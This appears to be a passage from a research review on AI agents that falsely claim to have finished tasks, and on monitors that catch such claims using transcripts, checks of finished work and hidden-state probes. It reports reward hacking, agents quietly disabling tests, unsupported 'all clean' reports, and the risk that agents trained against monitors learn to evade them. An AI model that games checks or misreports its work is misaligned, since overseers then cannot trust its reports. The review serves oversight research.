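Anthropic also cut flagged transcripts just before the misbehaviour and let both the trained model and the base model, which has only learned to predict text, continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were among the behaviours that increased most with training, while concealment and destructive actions became slightly less common. The comparison is biased towards finding increases, because the transcripts came from trained models that had already misbehaved at that point, but this bias can't explain why some behaviours increased and others decreased. For some of the increases, the researchers found training data in which very similar behaviour had been rewarded, as expected under the selection account.

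### Stating a problem and proceeding anyway

Sometimes an agent's own text shows that something is wrong. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies agents that acknowledge a conflict and then act without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables influence which others, given that nothing influences a variable called U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed the arrows and carried on without asking why they had appeared. The answer met the stated constraint, but the run failed. This behavior overlaps with reward hacking when the agent names the difference between the check and the goal and satisfies the check anyway. Zhang found the same behavior in real coding sessions, where agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

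Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs of a Qwen agent on command-line tasks. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%; p = 0.003). Counting words such as "however" and "wait" worked nearly as well. Of the 16 runs that used them most often, 14 failed. The first flag in a failed run also tended to come late, at a median of 84% of the way through.

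The result was not statistically significant with a second model, Gemma4-31B. Flagged runs failed 75% of the time and unflagged runs 55% (p = 0.31). Pandya and colleagues attribute much of the weaker result to 13 runs, eight of which failed, that the detector could not flag because they had no written reasoning. But leaving out all 13 widens the gap only from 20 to 25 percentage points, far below the 47 points for Qwen. The 43 Gemma runs are too few to show whether the effect is smaller in Gemma or absent.

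Task difficulty could explain even the Qwen result, since hard tasks produce more contradictions for an agent to notice and the comparison isn't between attempts at the same task.

### Whether the check triggers a "done" state

None of these studies identifies an internal "done" state that responds to the check instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues show that beliefs about a grader can change what a model does, but they measure only its behaviour. Pandya and colleagues read only the text. Anthropic's features concern rule-breaking and concealment, and nobody tested whether they make the model stop.

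The closest causal evidence is an Anthropic result on Claude Fable 5, reported by Højmark and colleagues. Probes showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and the difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the model used information about the grader to earn reward, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same information to judge when it has finished.

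The model may instead represent that something is wrong and finish anyway, which fits the Mythos Preview episodes at least as well. If passing the check produced the same internal state as doing the work, cheating should look like ordinary success in the model's activations. But in the leaked-answer case, features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active while the model completed the task. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' decision models similarly stopped despite internal evidence that a step had failed.

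An experiment could distinguish the possibilities by independently varying whether the visible tests pass and whether the real requirement is met. A researcher would first find a signal that causes an agent to stop, then measure it in all four combinations.

| Visible tests | Full requirement | A signal that follows the task | A signal that follows the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | met | high | high |
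| pass | not met | low | high |
| fail, because a test is faulty | met | high | low |
| fail | not met | low | low |

Probes trained on test results can't distinguish passing the check from doing the work, because their labels treat passing as success. Silva and colleagues' labels for full correctness have this limitation. To show that an agent knew the difference, a study would also need the agent to have seen evidence that the requirement was unmet or that the test was faulty. Otherwise, a signal that followed the check could reflect an honest mistake.

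## Monitoring agents for unjustified confidence

If training can't stop an agent from making false completion claims, a monitor might still catch them before anyone relies on them. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, a coding agent ran a code checker and filtered its output down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." That line shows that the check ran, but it can appear even when there are errors, so the claim lacked support whether or not the code was fine. A later run found a formatting error.

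For a monitor, unjustified confidence is a completion claim that the available evidence does not support. The available evidence includes what the agent saw during the run and what it could easily have checked with its own tools. Predicting failure is a different task, as these cases show:

| Outcome | What the agent reports | Should a failure predictor flag it? | Is the confidence unjustified? |
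|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | It admits that it could not finish | yes | no |
| Failure | It says the tests pass, but never ran them | yes | yes |
| Failure | It says it is done, after thorough checks that missed a hidden requirement | yes | no |
| Success | It says the tests pass, but never ran them | no | yes |

An agent that always admitted its failures would often set off a failure predictor but never a monitor for unjustified confidence. The last row matters because an agent that skips the tests when the code happens to work may skip them again when the code is broken.

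### Reading the transcript

FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra, compares an agent's report with the transcript of the preceding work. It picks out each checkable claim, looks for the relevant records and labels the claim faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. The error categories from the researchers' study of real sessions guide these checks. For example, it checks whether a test result belongs to the version of the code that the report describes. Its input excludes anything that happened after the report, such as a complaint from the user.

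The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports, using human labels as the reference. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were right | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 2.2% | 93.1% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% | 80.4% |

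F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the faithful and unfaithful classes. FaithDetector caught one unfaithful report that the baseline missed, in which the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll" although its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

The false alarm rate looks higher per report than per claim. If errors are independent and each report has nearly six claims, about 12% of entirely faithful reports would get at least one false alarm. Some false alarms occur because FaithDetector is too strict. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation had created a certain file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and that installation normally creates it.

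### Checking the finished work

A transcript contains only what the agent's tools returned, so a monitor that reads it can miss a problem that the agent never looked for. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for desktop software in which a separate model inspects the result instead. When the agent calls its finish action, this model receives the original instruction and access to the machine, with file editing blocked. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for finishing, so a confident account can't affect its verdict. It must find the requested result itself, and a side file that the agent created doesn't count as evidence. If something is missing, it sends the agent back to fix it, for up to three rounds.

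In one example, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The copy in the downloads folder was complete, but the calendar contained only 8 of the events, so the work failed the check.

The researchers tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. The agent fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the check and 23.1% without it, a difference of about four tasks. Average partial credit rose from 57.5% to 61.6%. The table shows the check's final verdicts on the 105 tasks that reached it.

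| Final verdict | Work fully correct | Work flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The check's rejections were nearly always right, but work that passed was barely more likely to be correct than work that reached the check. The fully correct share was 29% for work that passed and 28% for all work checked. These figures understate the check's usefulness because they leave out flaws that the agent fixed after an earlier rejection. Of the 28 tasks the check sent back at least once, six ended in success.

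Most of the flawed work that passed contained a wrong value or a misread instruction, and a separate checker can make the same mistake. Yang, Jian and colleagues judge that only 14 of the 68 wrong passes involved errors that this kind of check could have caught. The check did sometimes find a wrong value. In one case, it again worked out the status of 40 sales leads and found that one came from an outdated record.

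The whole system cost about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the same model working from screenshots. The saving comes mainly from letting the agent work through code, so it doesn't show that checking is cheap.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's progress throughout the run. Its harness keeps a list of milestones, and only a verifier can mark one complete. The verifier can search a file, read spreadsheet cells or look up the browser's current address. When the agent says it is done, an auditor reviews the task again.

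In one task, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three AI conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done when the spreadsheet had 8 of the 21 cities. The auditor rejected the claim and accepted the work only when all 21 were filled in. A baseline agent without the audit left many cells blank and ran out of steps.

Wu and colleagues also compared their verifier with one that sees only screenshots, on 354 runs with known outcomes. Their verifier recognised 81% of the truly completed tasks, compared with 67% for the screenshot-only one, and F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.76. These figures imply that about 28% of the tasks it accepted as complete were not, which is no better than with screenshots alone. The gain therefore came from rejecting fewer completed tasks.

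The full StructAgent system raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate on an easier set of desktop tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%. Planning, memory and error recovery also contributed, and another harness reached 60.2% with the same model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the audit.

### Reading hidden states

A probe could give a warning before there is any report or finished work to check. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained one to detect false completion reports by three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compare two yes-or-no judgments, with 1 for yes. φ_exec is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the report says or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful when

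φ_exec < φ_report

This is close to unjustified confidence, although it covers only the task as a whole, not claims about individual steps. Some tasks were impossible because a file reader was broken or a required download did not exist, and others were similar but solvable. The probe combines the hidden states from the first step, the last few steps and the current step.

Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, while language model judges that read the final answer, with or without the transcript, scored at most 0.84. But the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are much weaker than the model behind FaithDetector, so the result doesn't show that hidden states beat the best transcript monitors.

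Some of the probe's score also comes from the choice of tasks. All the unfaithful reports came from impossible tasks, but 63% of the faithful ones came from solvable tasks. A probe that detected only whether a task was impossible would reach an AUROC of about 0.82. To do as well as it did, the real probe must also have separated faithful from unfaithful reports on the impossible tasks, with an AUROC of at least about 0.75 if the test data had the same mix. Part of that separation may come from the prompt, because a third of the runs included an instruction to report failures honestly.

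Xu, Song and colleagues then used the probe during runs. When the estimated risk passed 50%, and again before the final report, the harness prompted the agent to review whether its evidence supported its progress and whether it needed to disclose a failure or a substitute source. The table shows how often the agents falsely reported completion, excluding runs with no clear outcome.

| Model | Prompt | Without the probe | With the probe |
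|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | "Don't give up!" | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report failures honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | "Don't give up!" | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report failures honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The effect is large and adds to that of the honest prompt. But asking the agent to review its evidence might work nearly as well at random moments, or in every run. In one of EVIGATE's three trials, random vetoes produced most of the benefit.

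Google has put probes into production for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. A probe uses hidden states the model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the prompt. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide.

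Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over many tokens dilutes a brief harmful passage. One of their solutions is to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. This may not work for monitors of completion claims, which would also have to handle long inputs. Recognising a false claim can require comparing the last message with a tool result from fifty turns earlier, and the mismatch may not be detectable from any single token.

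*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a small recurrent network to monitor long agent runs by reading the hidden states in sequence. The network scores every token, which is practical only if the network is part of the software that runs the model.

### Acting on a prediction of failure

Hidden states can also help decide when to abandon a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, after each of an agent's first six rounds, whether the run would fail. They tested the probes by replaying recorded runs of three small models in TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop, and ending a run if a probe's score passed a threshold.

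A successful run must pass all six checks, so the small risks of wrongly rejecting it add up. If two checks each keep 98% of successful runs, together they keep between 96% and 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they reject. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched for the combination of thresholds that saved the most tokens while keeping a chosen share of successful runs overall. With a target of 90%, they saved 25% to 60% of the tokens, depending on the model and task. With a target of 95%, they saved 45% in the best case.

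Predictors that used only visible behaviour did worse. For one model in WebShop, they saved 9.9% of the tokens at the 95% target, compared with 41.6% for the probe. However, the probes may have saved many of these tokens by recognising hard tasks. Recognising hard tasks is enough to save money, but in simulations by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, abandoning runs solved more tasks on the same budget only when the within-task AUROC was about 0.84 or more.

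Guaranteeing that the policy spares successful runs takes a lot of data. Even if it wrongly ends none of the n successful runs in a fresh test, the 95% confidence lower bound on the survival rate is only 0.05^(1/n). Guaranteeing a survival rate of 95% at that confidence level requires at least 59 successful runs, and guaranteeing 99% requires at least 299.

None of this detects unjustified confidence, because the policy treats an agent that would have admitted failure the same as one that would have claimed success.

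Acting on an accurate warning can make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts failure, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure during a run, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the least harmful version. The success rate of GLM-4.7 fell by at most about four percentage points, and didn't change with one version.

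The effect depends on three rates. If p is the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of would-be successes that it ruins, then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d

Intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B in the household simulator ALFWorld, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. This gives a threshold of about 82% and a predicted gain of 4.5 points. In the full test, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

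The pilot's rates would predict a loss of about 27 points for the same model on HotpotQA, but the actual loss was 2 to 7 points. A developer would therefore need a new pilot for each kind of task. The estimate of d can also be very noisy when few runs succeed, as in ALFWorld.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a critic with perfect predictions would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11. All the harm they observed on HotpotQA came from interrupting the agent in its first two steps, when it was about to succeed.

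A monitor of completion claims has an advantage here because it can wait until the agent says it has finished. StateAct's check, for example, rejected only one of 29 correct results. A late check can still do damage if the agent responds by changing correct work, so developers should measure r and d for it too.

### How many alarms would be right

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when serious misreporting is rare. Suppose that a company runs 10,000 agent sessions and that 2% of them end in a seriously misleading report, close to the rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat. Assume that a detector catches 90% of these reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then flags 180 of the 200 bad reports, along with 490 of the 9,800 others, so only about 27% of its alarms are right. The same detector does much better or worse at other rates:

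| Share of reports that are seriously misleading | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 37% | 3,330 | 315 | 91% |

FaithDetector's alarms were right 91% of the time partly because about a fifth of the claims in its test were unfaithful. If 2% of claims were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, its alarms would be right only about 44% of the time.

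Whether 27% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. For a person who would otherwise check reports at random, reading 670 reports to find 180 bad ones is a great improvement. If every alarm cancelled the agent's work, the company would lose 490 good sessions to stop 180 bad ones.

A second check can help, as in Google's combination of a probe and a language model. If a second detector with the same error rates reads only the 670 flagged reports, it keeps 162 of the true alarms and about 25 of the false ones, so about 87% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes. Two models that read the same transcript may well misunderstand it in the same way, so it makes sense to combine detectors that read different inputs.

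### What each design could catch

The three kinds of monitor have different blind spots. This table gives the likely result for some typical cases.

| Situation | Hidden states | Transcript | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent claims to have read files that it never opened, but its conclusion is right | possibly | yes | no |
| The import tool reports success, but the calendar is missing six events | unlikely | unlikely | yes |
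| The agent is heading for a false report but has not written it yet | possibly | only if its text shows signs | no |
| The agent misreads the instruction and carefully does the wrong thing | unlikely | sometimes | sometimes |

Checks on finished work are the most direct way to find missing results, but they don't show whether the agent did the work in the way it describes. Transcript monitors can check that and also point a reviewer to the evidence. Probes take the least compute to run and can react earliest, but they can detect only what the model represents internally, so they would miss a failed calendar import if the model had no sign of the failure.

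Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, so only the developers of a closed model could use them to monitor it. A company that pays to use such a model can still read its own transcripts and inspect the finished work.

Probes also need to be recalibrated for each agent, and Ruan and colleagues say their thresholds need fresh labelled data whenever the tasks change. For completion claims, those labels have to come from people or from a reliable check of the work, so a company can't use a probe instead of building such a check. Training an agent against any of these monitors may also weaken the monitor, because the agent can learn to avoid detection instead of making only claims it can support.
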